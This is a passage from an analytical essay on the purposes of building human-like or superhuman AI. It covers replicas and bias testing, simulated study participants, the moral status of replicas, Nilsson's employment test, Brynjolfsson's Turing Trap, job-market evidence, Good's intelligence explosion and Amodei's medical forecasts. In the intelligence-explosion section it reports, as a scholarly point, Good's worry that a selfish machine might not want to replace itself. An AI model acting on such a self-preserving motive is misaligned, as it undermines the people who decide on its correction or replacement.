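Researchers could also save a replica's state, ask it for a diagnosis, then restore that state and ask again with one detail of the case changed. If changing only the patient's name changed the diagnosis, they would have found a bias that is very hard to demonstrate in any one doctor.

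These benefits are good reasons to want human-level ability in a program, but they don't favour a replica of human intelligence over any other program with the same ability. Anyone can duplicate a chess program, run it on a faster computer or restart it from a saved position. The thousand hospitals need good diagnoses, and a program that reached them in a completely different way from a human doctor would be just as useful.

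### Machines that people can predict

Other benefits do depend on likeness to humans. Ying and colleagues say that people work well together partly because they can simulate each other's thoughts and predict each other's actions. When two people carry a table to a narrow door, each can guess which way the other will turn it. If a machine reasons as people do, its human partner can predict it in the same way, with less mental effort. Banerjee adds that a human-like system is easier to interpret and trust, which matters most in high-stakes settings such as healthcare and legal decisions.

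But a machine that is only partly like a human can mislead people. Someone who explains a legal rule clearly can usually apply it to a simple case, so we tend to trust a fluent explanation. A machine might explain the rule perfectly and then misapply it, and the more human it sounded, the less its user would expect the mistake. The Turing test results show that a short instruction can make a model seem much more human without making its reasoning more human.

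For a similar reason, Bryson (2010), in *Robots Should Be Slaves*, recommends making machines less human-like. She thinks builders should avoid giving robots a human form if they can, and should let owners see the program as well as the friendly interface. Owners would then understand more accurately what the machine is doing and see it as less human.

People can also learn to predict machines that are nothing like them. For example, they can guess where a lift will stop without imagining being one. Dietrich and colleagues say autopilots are useful because they pay attention better and recognise problems faster than most human pilots, so making them more like human pilots would take away what makes them useful.

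A machine that works closely with people on open-ended problems does need something more. Dietrich and colleagues think it should be a team player, like us. It should know when it can't solve a problem alone and understand its teammates' strengths and weaknesses well enough to ask the right one for help. Psychologists call the ability to work out what others believe and want theory of mind. But a machine could understand people without resembling them, just as a vet can predict what a frightened dog will do without thinking like a dog.

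Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ToM4AI 2026*, think it remains unclear whether a machine could have the benefits of human theory of mind without the emotions and motives that go with it in people. They point out that this ability developed in creatures who need each other's trust, fear being cast out of the group, and will die. They also defend some human biases, which engineers tend to see as flaws, because these biases foster trust and save time in guessing what others will do.

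Still, Alon and colleagues end by suggesting that human-like social intelligence should perhaps not be AI engineers' ultimate goal. They hope that avoiding it would make people less inclined to see machines as human. Machines also don't necessarily have to acquire an ability the way people did. Engineers, for example, arrived at the airfoil through experiments, while birds evolved it over millions of years.

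### Standing in for people

A simulated participant in a study has to be human-like, because the researcher wants to know what people would do, not what the best answer is. Ying and colleagues mention using simulated participants to try out studies in advance, to test products, and perhaps to replace some human participants in the social sciences.

A simulation of this kind has to reproduce the differences between people as well as their average answer. These differences can be large. For one item in Ying and colleagues' experiment, participants rated from 0 to 100 how supportive it was to say, "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art." The average rating was 69.4, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary) of 21.6.

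Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a friendlier version of this remark would score five points higher. If scores have a standard deviation of 21.6, she needs about 290 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If her simulated participants gave the right average but varied only half as much as real people, she would conclude that 73 per group was enough. With 73 real people per group, her chance of detecting the difference would be about 29%.

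A simulation can also get the average right for the wrong reasons. Centaur, the language model trained on records of psychology experiments, earned about as much as people do in a slot-machine game, but Namazova and colleagues found that it didn't explore the way people do. A researcher could have relied on Centaur to predict how much people would earn, but would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how they explore.

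A simulation that was accurate about one question may not be accurate about a new one, so a researcher still has to compare its answers with those of some real participants, which reduces the savings. Simulation is most useful for choosing among many possible designs before testing the best few on people.

None of this requires a replica of a human mind. A simulation for testing products has to predict which products people will choose, but it doesn't have to be able to write a poem or comfort a friend. A replica of one person would be little use for predicting how a thousand people will vary. Simulation can also spare real people from distressing experiments, but if a copy of a human mind felt the distress, the researcher would have the same ethical problem as before.

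### Whether a replica could be wronged

Dietrich and colleagues warn that a replica with a human psychology could suffer. Their argument starts from stress, which they say even bacteria register, and they count stress about imagined future events as suffering. They expect that the boards that approve experiments on people would intervene well before anyone built such a machine for science.

The same features that make copies useful make the moral problem worse. If one replica can suffer, a thousand copies can suffer a thousand times as much. A copy that runs a hundred times faster than a person could go through months of misery in a day. A scientist who restored a saved state to repeat a frightening test would frighten the machine each time.

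Dietrich and colleagues also think people would treat such machines badly, judging by how people treat each other and animals. They cite an International Labour Organization estimate that 40.3 million people are enslaved, and say people would naturally think of intelligent machines as slaves or unpaid servants.

The step from registering stress to suffering is the weakest part of the argument. A chess program can look ahead, find that a move loses, and choose another, but few people think it suffers. Bacteria register stress too, and Dietrich and colleagues don't claim that bacteria suffer. Dietrich and colleagues need a further reason to think that imagining bad events hurts a machine as it hurts a person. Intelligence alone doesn't provide that reason, though a copy of the processes behind human fear might.

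Bryson uses this gap to defend the opposite view of machines and service. She says that a robot can't be frustrated unless it has goals it can't meet, and that even then it need not mind, because its builders could make it treat frustration as a sign that it needs a new plan. By "slaves" she means servants that people own, and she thinks having servants is good as long as nobody is dehumanised. She argues that because people decide what robots are like, builders have a duty to make robots that their owners owe nothing. For example, a robot's memories should be backed up continuously and its body should be easy to replace, so that nobody hesitates over whether to save a person or a robot from a fire.

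Bryson also thinks that treating machines as persons harms people. They may give machines time and affection they would otherwise give each other, and companies and armies may blame machines for decisions they are responsible for. When a train skips a stop at an unstaffed station, for example, nobody is there to apologise or arrange a taxi. She fears that people who see machines as responsible agents will find it easier to excuse the train company.

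Bryson thinks it unlikely that anyone could make a robot suffer, but her main argument is about what we should choose to build. Dietrich and colleagues are not quite fair when they say she simply assumes that AI systems won't be conscious. In an update to *Clones should not be slaves* (2015), she agrees that nobody should own a moral subject, a being whose interests matter for its own sake. She argues that people will in practice own whatever they manufacture, so they shouldn't manufacture moral subjects. Both sides therefore oppose building a replica that can suffer.

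They disagree more about whether builders can be confident of avoiding it. Backups make a robot easy to replace, but they wouldn't make its suffering less real. Bryson's advice also requires builders to know which features make something a moral subject and to be able to leave them out, which is harder with a system trained on human behaviour. According to *Social Robots and Society*, the dispute over whether we owe robots moral consideration depends partly on whether they can have the relevant properties or only imitate them. A machine trained to talk like a frightened person might feel no fear, but its builders couldn't tell from what it said.

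The philosopher Petersen accepts that people could create artificial persons with the same moral standing as humans, but denies that having them do menial work would simply be a new form of slavery. One possible defence of his view is that a machine could be built to enjoy such work. That defence doesn't apply to a faithful copy of a human mind, which would find the work as tedious as most people do. Its builders would have to change it to make it content, which would make it a less faithful copy.

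Bryson's advice causes a similar problem for people who want a replica for company. A machine that its owner can switch off, restore from a backup and forget without wronging it may be pleasant to talk to, but it isn't the equal they wanted, and they would have no right to own an equal.

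## Doing human work as the purpose

Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, wrote in his history of the field that the urge to build machines that can do paid work will be irresistible (Nilsson, 2010). His reason was that machines may be cheaper than people, however many people there are. He was answering Hayes and Ford, who thought copying human intelligence was pointless because there are already plenty of humans. A machine built for paid work doesn't have to resemble a person or be anyone's equal, as long as it does the job.

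### Nilsson's employment test

In 2005 Nilsson proposed replacing Turing's imitation game with an employment test, which AI programs would pass if they could do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Researchers could measure progress by the fraction of jobs that machines did acceptably. The Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit, quotes his sample of jobs, which included dishwasher, paralegal, roofer's helper, geographer and marriage counsellor. Nilsson expected some colleagues to complain that the test was far too hard, and he asked what they thought human-level AI meant, since humans do all of those jobs.

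The score depends on how we count jobs. In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, Nilsson (2008) took his sample from a list of more than 1,500 jobs. If every job counts equally, automating geographers' work adds as much to the score as automating shop assistants' work, although there are far more shop assistants. Counting workers or wages instead would give a different score for the same machines.

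Nilsson also decided that the test should measure machines' ability to do a job, even if nobody uses them for it, according to *What is AGI?* (2013) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of AI. One reason was that many of today's jobs will disappear anyway, as making buggy whips did. Employment figures therefore can't show how close machines are to passing the test. For example, a hotel might keep its receptionists because guests like them, even if a machine could do their work.

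MIRI suggests giving machines a vocational exam for each job, such as the written and driving tests for a lorry driver's licence. Passing every exam on a long list would be more than any one person could do.

Nilsson argued for general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, even though a large enough collection of narrow programs could also pass the employment test. The general-purpose systems would start with a minimal, though still extensive, set of built-in abilities, including the ability to improve by learning. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) adopted this as a practical goal for AGI research. Nilsson had set a smaller challenge of the same kind in 1996, asking for a robot that could run errands in an ordinary office building for a year without returning to the factory for reprogramming.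 Its builders couldn't program every errand in advance, because they wouldn't know what people in the building would ask for.

A similar problem arises across the economy. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) reports in *The Turing Trap* that 60% of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. Someone who had written a separate program for every job in 1940 would have to write new programs for the jobs most people do today. A system that could learn jobs as people do would only need to be taught the new ones. This is a good reason to want generality, but it has to outweigh the cost of building a general system when a few hundred narrow programs might do most of the work employers want done this year.

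OpenAI's 2018 charter also defines AGI by paid work, but it sets a different standard. Nilsson asked for acceptable performance, so a machine as good as an ordinary paralegal would count towards his test, but it would not meet OpenAI's definition, which requires machines to outperform people. OpenAI's definition also covers most economically valuable work rather than all of it. If office work made up more than half of all economic value, a system that outperformed people at it but couldn't do manual work such as washing dishes might qualify as AGI under the charter, even though it couldn't do many of the jobs on Nilsson's list.

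The economic value of a task also changes as machines get better at it. If machines made translation almost free, people might spend much less on it in total, and translation would then count for less in OpenAI's definition, even though the machines could do as much as before. Anyone who uses the definition as a test therefore has to choose which year's prices to use. Nilsson's fraction has a similar problem, because the list of jobs changes too. Both measures also leave out unpaid work, such as looking after one's own children.

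### From substitute to trap

Brynjolfsson thinks machines that do human work could create enormous wealth, but he worries about who would get it. He calls such machines "human-like", though his argument applies to any machine that does a person's job well enough, however it works. He distinguishes automation, in which a machine substitutes for a worker, from augmentation, in which a machine lets a worker do more, or do something new, so the employer needs both the worker and the machine.

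Suppose a bookkeeper earns $30 an hour, and a machine can do her whole job equally well. If the machine costs $40 an hour to run, she keeps her job but can't bargain for more than $40. If the cost falls to $12, she has to accept $12 or leave. Her wage w can be no higher than the machine's hourly cost c:

w ≤ c

This is true however valuable bookkeeping is. Even if good accounts save the company $100 an hour, it won't pay her $30 for work it can get for $12.

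Now suppose the $12 machine only checks her entries, so she can serve twice as many clients. The machine is useless without her, and the company could afford to pay her more than before. Whether it does depends partly on how many other people could do her part of the work. Brynjolfsson gives the similar example of a bulldozer. An employer will pay much more for a worker who has one than for a worker with a shovel. He thinks augmentation has been far more important than automation for most of the past two centuries, and points out that median wages have risen more than tenfold since 1820.

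If a machine does only bookkeeping and other employers pay $25 an hour for work it can't do, the bookkeeper can take one of those jobs. A machine that passed Nilsson's test would limit her wage in those jobs too, so AGI would threaten her pay much more than any one narrow program does.

The Foresight Institute offers some reassurance based on the law of comparative advantage, under which two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, unless it is better by the same proportion at everything. The institute recommends building machines whose strengths differ from ours, so that people will always have something worth selling. But the law doesn't guarantee that people will be paid well for it. If a company can always run one more machine for $2 an hour, and that machine cooks as much as a person, nobody needs to pay a cook more than $2 an hour.

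Nilsson quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who accepts that wages might fall too low for most people to live on. Hanson thinks people could still live comfortably on a small part of the greatly increased wealth. Nilsson also expected total output to rise, and wrote that society would have to find ways to share it fairly.

Brynjolfsson agrees that this could work in principle, but doubts it would last. Workers now have some power because employers need what they know. A company can't own the knowledge in a bookkeeper's head, but it can own a machine that has the same knowledge. He draws on a theory of contracts in which whoever controls something indispensable earns more and has more say in decisions. People with nothing the machines' owners needed would depend on those owners' goodwill. The owners could also use their wealth to gain political power, and everyone else would then have no way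 to improve their position. He calls this the Turing Trap.

Brynjolfsson's main precedent is free trade. Economists recommended it on the understanding that the winners would compensate people who lost their jobs, but he says the winners broke that bargain once they had gained power. Public pensions are a precedent on the other side. Many countries pay them to retired people, whom no employer needs, and retired people have kept them partly by voting. But the taxes that fund pensions come largely from people whose work is in demand, and a fully automated economy would have few such people. The trap is a serious possibility, but it depends on how well democratic institutions keep working, which nobody can predict from the economics of wages.

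### Who gains from copying people

According to Brynjolfsson, three groups have reasons to prefer automation even when augmentation would be better for society.

Technologists like to copy human abilities because they already know the task is possible and useful. For example, a professor who needs a project for her students will find it much easier to propose a machine that climbs stairs than to think of something useful that nobody has ever done. The Turing test made imitating humans seem an especially inspiring goal.

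Managers can replace a person with a machine one task at a time, without redesigning the rest of the business, and can easily measure whether the change worked. Labour is the largest cost in almost every company, and many investors prefer businesses that can grow without hiring.

Policymakers have made labour relatively expensive through taxes. In the United States in 2021, the top federal tax rate was 37% on wages but 20% on long-term capital gains. Brynjolfsson compares two companies that each use AI to make a billion dollars in profit, one with a thousand workers and the other with none. If the workers earned $100,000 each and paid a quarter of it in tax, the government would collect $25 million more from the first company and its staff. The example illustrates the government's loss better than the company's reason to automate, because the company pays only part of that tax. But that part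 still makes each worker more expensive than a machine that costs the same before tax.

Brynjolfsson argues that these incentives are excessive because the people who decide to automate don't bear all the losses that result. When a factory town loses its jobs, its shops lose customers and its families suffer, but the factory's owner bears none of these losses. Brynjolfsson would tax wages no more heavily than capital, and perhaps less, rather than slow technology down. He would also have governments support training, because a company that trains a worker may lose her to a competitor.

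He also thinks managers underestimate how hard it is to automate a whole job. AI may read mammograms better than a radiologist, but a standard list of the job's tasks has 26 others, such as comforting a worried patient. In 2018, he and two colleagues published a study of 950 occupations that found none in which machine learning could do every task. That result predates today's language models, so it is better evidence of why companies started with single tasks than of how many they can automate now.

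### Automating ancient Greece

Brynjolfsson's other main claim is that copying what people already do creates less value than doing something new. He asks us to imagine that Daedalus, the legendary Greek craftsman, built machines 3,500 years ago that did all the work of his fellow Greeks, including herding sheep, making pots, weaving tunics, mending carts and letting the blood of the sick.

If machines did all the work of the ancient Greeks, output per hour of human labour would become infinite, because nobody would have to work, and the Greeks could spend their lives at leisure. But the products would be no better than before. A family with ten pots might want twenty if they were free, but probably not a thousand. Free bloodletting wouldn't cure an infection, and more carts wouldn't get anyone across the Atlantic in a day. In Brookings' *The Turing Trap* (2022), a recorded conversation about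 his essay, Brynjolfsson describes this outcome as an upper bound on the benefit of replacing people in existing tasks.

The same thing can happen in a single business. By selling books online, Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, let customers choose from a far larger selection, read reviews, and shop at any hour without leaving home. If he had instead put robots behind the tills of ordinary bookshops, he would have saved some wages.

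The upper bound in the Greek example holds only because Daedalus automates a fixed list of tasks, which leaves out his own job of inventing things. If his machines could learn any work that people can learn, as Nilsson wanted, some of them could do research and might eventually discover antibiotics and build aeroplanes. People did both with no more than human ability. The bound therefore doesn't apply to machines that copy the human ability to find new tasks.

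This objection weakens Brynjolfsson's case against human-level AGI as a source of wealth, but it doesn't give the Greeks any more bargaining power. If the machines invent the new goods as well as making them, people will have even less to offer in return. His claim about value is more convincing as advice to someone choosing what to build with today's narrower systems. A tool that does something no human can, such as predicting a protein's structure, may well be worth more to them than one that does a clerk's work more cheaply.

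### Replacing one person's skill and helping another

*The Turing Transformation* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2023) argues that Brynjolfsson's distinction is a poor guide to who gains and who loses, because a machine that replaces one person's skill may let many others do work that used to require that skill.

London taxi drivers have to memorise the city's streets, which usually takes three or four years. Now a phone can find the route for any driver. This automates something taxi drivers already did, and their wages have fallen. It has also allowed people who could drive but didn't know the streets to carry passengers. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and Agrawal and colleagues say more than ten times as many now drive for Uber alone.

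They explain this with a model in which every product requires two tasks, one that takes a rare skill, like finding the route, and one that doesn't, like driving. The following numbers are invented but satisfy the model's assumptions. Suppose there are 100 skilled workers and 200 unskilled ones. A skilled worker who spends half the day on each task produces $100 of output, and can earn up to that amount. The unskilled workers are so bad at the first task that no company hires them, and they earn $60 a day working for themselves.

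Then an AI system learns to do the first task. Anyone can now spend the whole day on the second task, as follows:

| Step | Per worker per day |
|---|---|
| Output if a full day on the second task doubled production | $200 |
| After losing a quarter because person and machine must coordinate | $150 |
| After paying a fifth of that for the AI | $120 |

If workers receive everything that is left, all 300 can earn $120 a day. Their total daily income rises from at most $22,000 to $36,000, and the pay gap between skilled and unskilled workers disappears. Although the machine was built to replace a human skill, it has augmented the workers who lacked that skill.

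The model is more optimistic than the taxi trade justifies, because it holds the product's price fixed however much people produce. In practice, more drivers usually means lower fares. Workers' gains also depend on who owns the AI. An owner without competitors could raise the AI's price from $30 to $90 a day, leaving each worker with $60 and the unskilled no better off. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that AI's owners may have enough market power to do this. They also acknowledge that if every worker already had the rare skill, adopting AI could lower wages, which would be a Turing Trap.

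They also argue against the distinction because technologies that augment people can increase inequality. Computers and the internet did things no person could do. They raised the earnings of well-educated people who could make good use of the information they provided, and displaced many bookkeepers and clerks in the middle of the income range.

It can be hard to tell whether a tool augments or automates work. Brynjolfsson praises software that suggests what call-centre workers should say, and calls it augmentation because a person still handles the call. Agrawal and colleagues discuss a similar tool, which Brynjolfsson had studied, and count it as automation because skilled workers already worked out the right answers themselves. Both note that the least experienced workers benefited most, which is more useful for workers and employers to know than either label.

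Agrawal and colleagues therefore recommend looking for skills that earn a few people unusually high incomes and building machines that give those skills to everyone. A program that made good diagnoses might lower doctors' incomes while letting nurses, who are far more numerous, treat more patients themselves.

This is a good answer to the view that copying human abilities always harms workers, but it assumes the machine leaves people something to do. If the machine could also do the second task, it would replace the unskilled workers along with the skilled ones, and its cost would again limit everyone's wage. A self-driving taxi, for instance, replaces both the person who knew the streets and the person who could drive. The argument therefore supports narrow programs that copy scarce skills much more than it supports AGI.

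### Young workers in exposed jobs

Employment records can help test whether machines that do human work are replacing workers, so they are relevant to the purpose of reproducing human abilities. They can't be used to test whether AI explains how minds work or solves problems that people can't, and so far they only cover systems that do parts of jobs.

The best-known study uses payroll records from ADP, the largest provider of payroll software in the United States according to Fortune (2026). Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen sorted occupations by how exposed their tasks are to AI, then tracked employment in each age group after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Thompson reports in *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People* that the first version of the study, from August 2025, found a 13% fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed jobs,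 such as software development and customer service.

In November of that year, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) reported a 16% relative decline for the same age group. This figure allows for shocks that affected whole companies, so a company that lost a big contract and cut every department equally would not add to it. By August 2026, with data up to June, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put employment of young workers in exposed occupations 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with that of their less-exposed peers. They found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no evidence of widespread job losses. The three percentages may not be exactly comparable, but the researchers say the gap has widened steadily.

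A gap of 19% compares employment of young people in exposed jobs with that of their peers in less-exposed jobs, so it doesn't show how many lost their jobs. If both groups started at 100 and the less-exposed group rose to 110, a 19% gap would put the exposed group at about 89, a fall of 11%. If the less-exposed group rose to 125 instead, the same gap would put the exposed group at 101, slightly above where it started. GPA's *[US] Researchers find no notable AI-related rise in unemployment* (2026) reports that total US employment has grown by around 6% since late 2022, and has also grown in the most exposed occupations.

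The study is not an experiment, so something other than AI may have hurt young workers in these jobs. Remote work is one plausible cause. Many jobs that AI can help with can be done on a computer at home, where beginners are harder to train. A company that switched to remote work might therefore hire fewer graduates even if it never used AI. Technology companies, which employ many young programmers, may also have been cutting back for reasons unrelated to AI.

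Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked both explanations in the 2025 version. The pattern remained when they excluded technology firms, and when they excluded occupations that can be done remotely. If remote work were the whole cause, the gap should have disappeared among on-site jobs. Remote work could still explain part of the gap in office jobs, and the check doesn't rule out other causes that affect young workers in exposed occupations everywhere.

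SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT came out on 30 November of that year, so it can't explain any decline that began in the spring or summer.

If AI is a cause, two findings help to decide between Brynjolfsson and his critics. Employment fell mostly in occupations where AI automates work rather than augmenting it, as Brynjolfsson would expect. Agrawal and colleagues would expect automation to help less-skilled workers, as the call-centre software did, but in these findings the newest workers did worst. The call-centre result is compatible with this, because the software made inexperienced people better at their jobs once they had been hired, but a company whose staff each handle more calls may hire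 fewer beginners.

The wage cap has less support so far. In the 2025 data, employers adjusted mainly by employing fewer young people rather than by paying them less. Employers may find it easier to leave a post unfilled than to cut anyone's pay. If so, the bookkeeper would keep her $30 an hour, but a graduate hoping to join her would not get an interview.

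## Solving problems that humans cannot

Human researchers, or machines that only matched them, might eventually cure Alzheimer's disease. People who want machines to go far beyond human level hope to solve such problems much sooner, and to solve some that people never would.

Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, predicted that people would hand all the problems of science and technology to machines and no longer need to work. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) expected major medical advances every month. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, lists a cure for all known diseases and an end to poverty among the possible benefits, and human extinction among the possible dangers.

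### Good's argument step by step

In 1965 Good explained how a single machine could lead to all this. His argument has five steps:

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine, which far surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine can therefore design a better machine than any person can, and so a better machine than itself.
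4. The new machine can do the same, and so can its successors, until they leave human intelligence far behind. Good called this rapid growth an intelligence explosion.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need to make, provided it is docile.

Good was too optimistic about how soon people would build the first machine. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1965 he thought it would more likely than not happen before the end of the century. His mistake doesn't affect the later steps, which concern what happens once such a machine exists. Chalmers gives a reason to think people can build machines that at least reach human level. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it much faster.

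Some ways of reaching human level might not lead any further. A perfect simulation of a brain would be as intelligent as that brain, and simulating the brain more accurately wouldn't make it more intelligent. Chalmers therefore relies on methods that engineers can easily improve, which he calls extendible. If they trained a system to human level, for example, they could then try a better learning algorithm or train it for longer.

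Good's third step compares the machine with one person at a time, but large teams design advanced machines. A machine that was slightly better at design than any single engineer in a company might still be worse than all of them working together. Its owners could run thousands of copies, which might work as a team, but then the argument also depends on how well the copies cooperate and how many computers are available to run them.

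The fourth step depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose we can measure intelligence well enough to say that one system is 10% more intelligent than another. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than 100 times as intelligent as the system that started the process. But if the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total is

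1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … ≈ 1.21

However many generations there are, the machines never become more than about 21% more intelligent than the system they started from.

Chalmers suspects that gains would grow rather than shrink. He says the difference in ability between Turing and an average person is fairly small, yet it enabled Turing to design a computer when an average person would have designed nothing of importance. But almost everything in Turing's subject remained to be discovered. If each improvement makes the next one harder to find, designers may need to become much more intelligent just to maintain the same rate of progress. Only experience of designing such machines can show which effect is stronger.

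Even a machine that could design a better one might not do so. Good worried in 1962 that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. Chalmers thinks a lack of motivation is the most likely obstacle, because people may decide to prevent an intelligence explosion and machines may see no advantage in creating their successors. He also points out that most feedback loops in nature stop when they run out of resources such as energy.

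The last step assumes that machines that are good at designing machines will also be good at whatever people want from them. Chalmers considers whether programming ability might explode while the ability to solve scientific or social problems does not. He answers that a system that is very good at design may be able to build another system that has the missing ability. This is more plausible for mathematics, where a designer can easily test whether the new system works, than for a problem like keeping the peace between two countries.

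The whole argument may be unlikely even if each step is likely. Muehlhauser (2012) gives this as a reason not to tell detailed stories about the future. If each of the five steps had an 80% chance of being right, given the ones before it, the chance that all five were right would be about 33%. Someone who thought a rapid end to most disease was one possible outcome might still consider that chance well worth pursuing, depending on the risks.

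### More hardware

A simpler way to exceed human intelligence may be to build a human-level machine and give it more hardware. Good imagined starting in 1962 with a machine that had the potential intelligence of a small lizard. He thought people could probably build one with the potential intelligence of a baby for many times the cost, and reach "the baby Newton and better" for a small percentage more.

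The last part of this estimate seems reasonable because Newton's brain was presumably not much bigger than other people's. But if so, its size doesn't explain why he was a better physicist, and a slightly larger machine might not be a better physicist either.

Good considered whether a very large brain might be too hard to organise, as some businesses and countries are. He doubted it, because there are other reasons why human brains are no bigger. For instance, a person with a much larger head might be top-heavy, but a machine that fills a building would not have this problem.

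Hardware could also make a machine faster. Chalmers quotes a 1996 argument by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later stopped endorsing it. It assumes that computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that human-level machines take over the research. After two years their speed doubles, so they need only one year for the next two years' worth of work, then six months, and so on:

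2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

Speed would become infinite within four years, though Chalmers notes that the laws of physics would stop this at some point. Chip factories might stop it much sooner, because designers who think twice as fast can't make a factory run twice as fast.

Chalmers also distinguishes speed from intelligence, and a puzzle that Roitblat describes illustrates the difference. A chessboard has 32 black and 32 red squares, and two red squares are removed from opposite corners. Can 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, cover the rest? A fast computer could try every arrangement. But there are about 13 million ways to cover a complete chessboard, and about 20,000 times as many for a board with ten squares on each side, so a machine a thousand times faster would soon fall behind as boards get bigger. Each domino covers one square of each colour, and there are now 32 black squares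 and only 30 red ones, so the dominoes can't cover the board. This reasoning works for a board of any even size, and takes a person a few seconds once she has thought of it.

A faster machine with human intelligence could also spend more time looking for ideas like this one. If it did a century of good human thinking in a year, it might prove theorems that no mathematician would live long enough to prove. For many purposes it would then be superhuman, even if a person with enough time could follow every step. According to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, Good thought computers might become a million times faster than the brain, but that an ultraintelligent machine would probably still need to do an enormous number of things at once.

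### A century of medicine in ten years

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei tried to estimate how much good such machines could do. He runs the AI company Anthropic, so he has a financial interest in people expecting a lot from AI, and he worries about sounding like a propagandist. He imagines an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone for weeks at a time. Its owners can run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person.

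Amodei guesses that biology and medicine would then make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He expects doctors to be able to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, eliminate most cancer, prevent Alzheimer's disease and perhaps double the human lifespan. He admits that this list isn't based on any rigorous method.

Amodei thinks more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new technique for measuring or changing living things. One example is CRISPR, a gene-editing technique that came from part of the immune system of bacteria. Scientists had known about that part since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He also says that the same few researchers often make several such discoveries. He concludes that talent limits the rate of discovery more than laboratory time does, and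 that powerful AI could speed up discovery at least tenfold.

Hindsight makes the delay look easier to avoid than it was. In the 1980s, biologists knew of a huge number of unexplained features of bacteria, most of which have not led to anything like CRISPR. A more intelligent researcher might have picked the right one sooner, but she would probably have had to test many others too. Researchers who make several discoveries may have better laboratories and more money than their colleagues, as well as more talent.

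Amodei says that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, and suggests that reductions of 95% or more are possible. At 2% a year, a century of progress would cut the death rate by 87%, and a 95% reduction would take 148 years. His forecast for cancer therefore requires well over the 50 to 100 years of progress he expects from AI.

Amodei doesn't think intelligence could solve every problem at once, and he lists five things that would limit it.

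| Limit | Example | What more intelligence could do |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace. | Find ways to learn from cells in a dish what now takes live animals. |
| Lack of data | Particle physicists have many theories but too little data to choose between them. | Help build a bigger particle accelerator sooner. |
| Complexity | Nobody can predict the movements of a chaotic system very far ahead. | Predict only slightly further. |
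| Constraints from people | The law requires clinical trials, and people are slow to change their habits. | Help improve the system of trials. |
| Physical laws | Nothing can travel faster than light. | Nothing. |

He expects these limits to be most severe at first. Over time, machines would find ways around many of them, though not around the laws of physics.

Clinical trials show both the limits and the ways around them. Amodei says trials are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug lets patients live a few months longer, and researchers need a very large study to detect such a small benefit. If a drug's effect is half as large, they need about four times as many patients. The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 worked so well that regulators approved them in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough.

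Better drugs would therefore need smaller trials to show that they work, but not to show that they are safe. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000, researchers have to treat about 30,000 people for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, however well the drug works. Some harms also take years to appear. Amodei recognises a similar problem with drugs against ageing, which happens over decades, and hopes that researchers will find reliable early signs that such drugs are working.

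### Thinking time and waiting time

Suppose a research project takes ten years. The researchers spend 30% of that time thinking and the rest waiting for cells to grow, for equipment to arrive and for patients to respond to treatment. If a machine does the thinking s times faster, the project takes

7 + 3/s years

Even if the machine thinks instantly, the project still takes seven years. It would help far more with a project that was 90% thinking.

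| Speed of thinking | Project with 30% thinking | Project with 90% thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 10 years | 10 years |
| 10 times faster | 7.3 years | 1.9 years |
| 100 times faster | 7.03 years | 1.09 years |
| Instant | 7 years | 1 year |

Amodei's forecast requires progress about ten times faster than today's. If machines sped up only the thinking, this would be possible only where thinking now takes up at least 90% of research time. That is roughly true of pure mathematics, but not of medicine.

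However, machines could work on many projects at once. If they started ten of these projects together, all ten would finish after seven years, as long as there were enough laboratories and patients. For this reason, Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but he is very sceptical about 100 years of progress in one year. Working in parallel doesn't bring the first discovery any sooner, and it doesn't help when one discovery depends on another. If a second seven-year project can't start until the first has finished, the two take 14 years however many machines there are.

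Machines could reduce the waiting time too, by choosing experiments better. Suppose the seven years are spent on seven year-long experiments, and only the last one succeeds. A machine that thought instantly and found the right experiment on its third attempt would finish in three years. The seven-year limit applies only if the number of experiments stays the same, and much of the case for superintelligence depends on how much it could reduce that number.

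Sometimes a prediction can replace an experiment. Biologists used to need laboratory equipment to find a protein's structure, and can now often use AlphaFold's prediction instead. But AlphaFold learned from structures that laboratories had already measured, and for many questions in medicine nobody has collected nearly as much data. Amodei, who used to measure proteins himself, says biological data is often noisy and leaves a lot out, such as which type of cell a protein came from.

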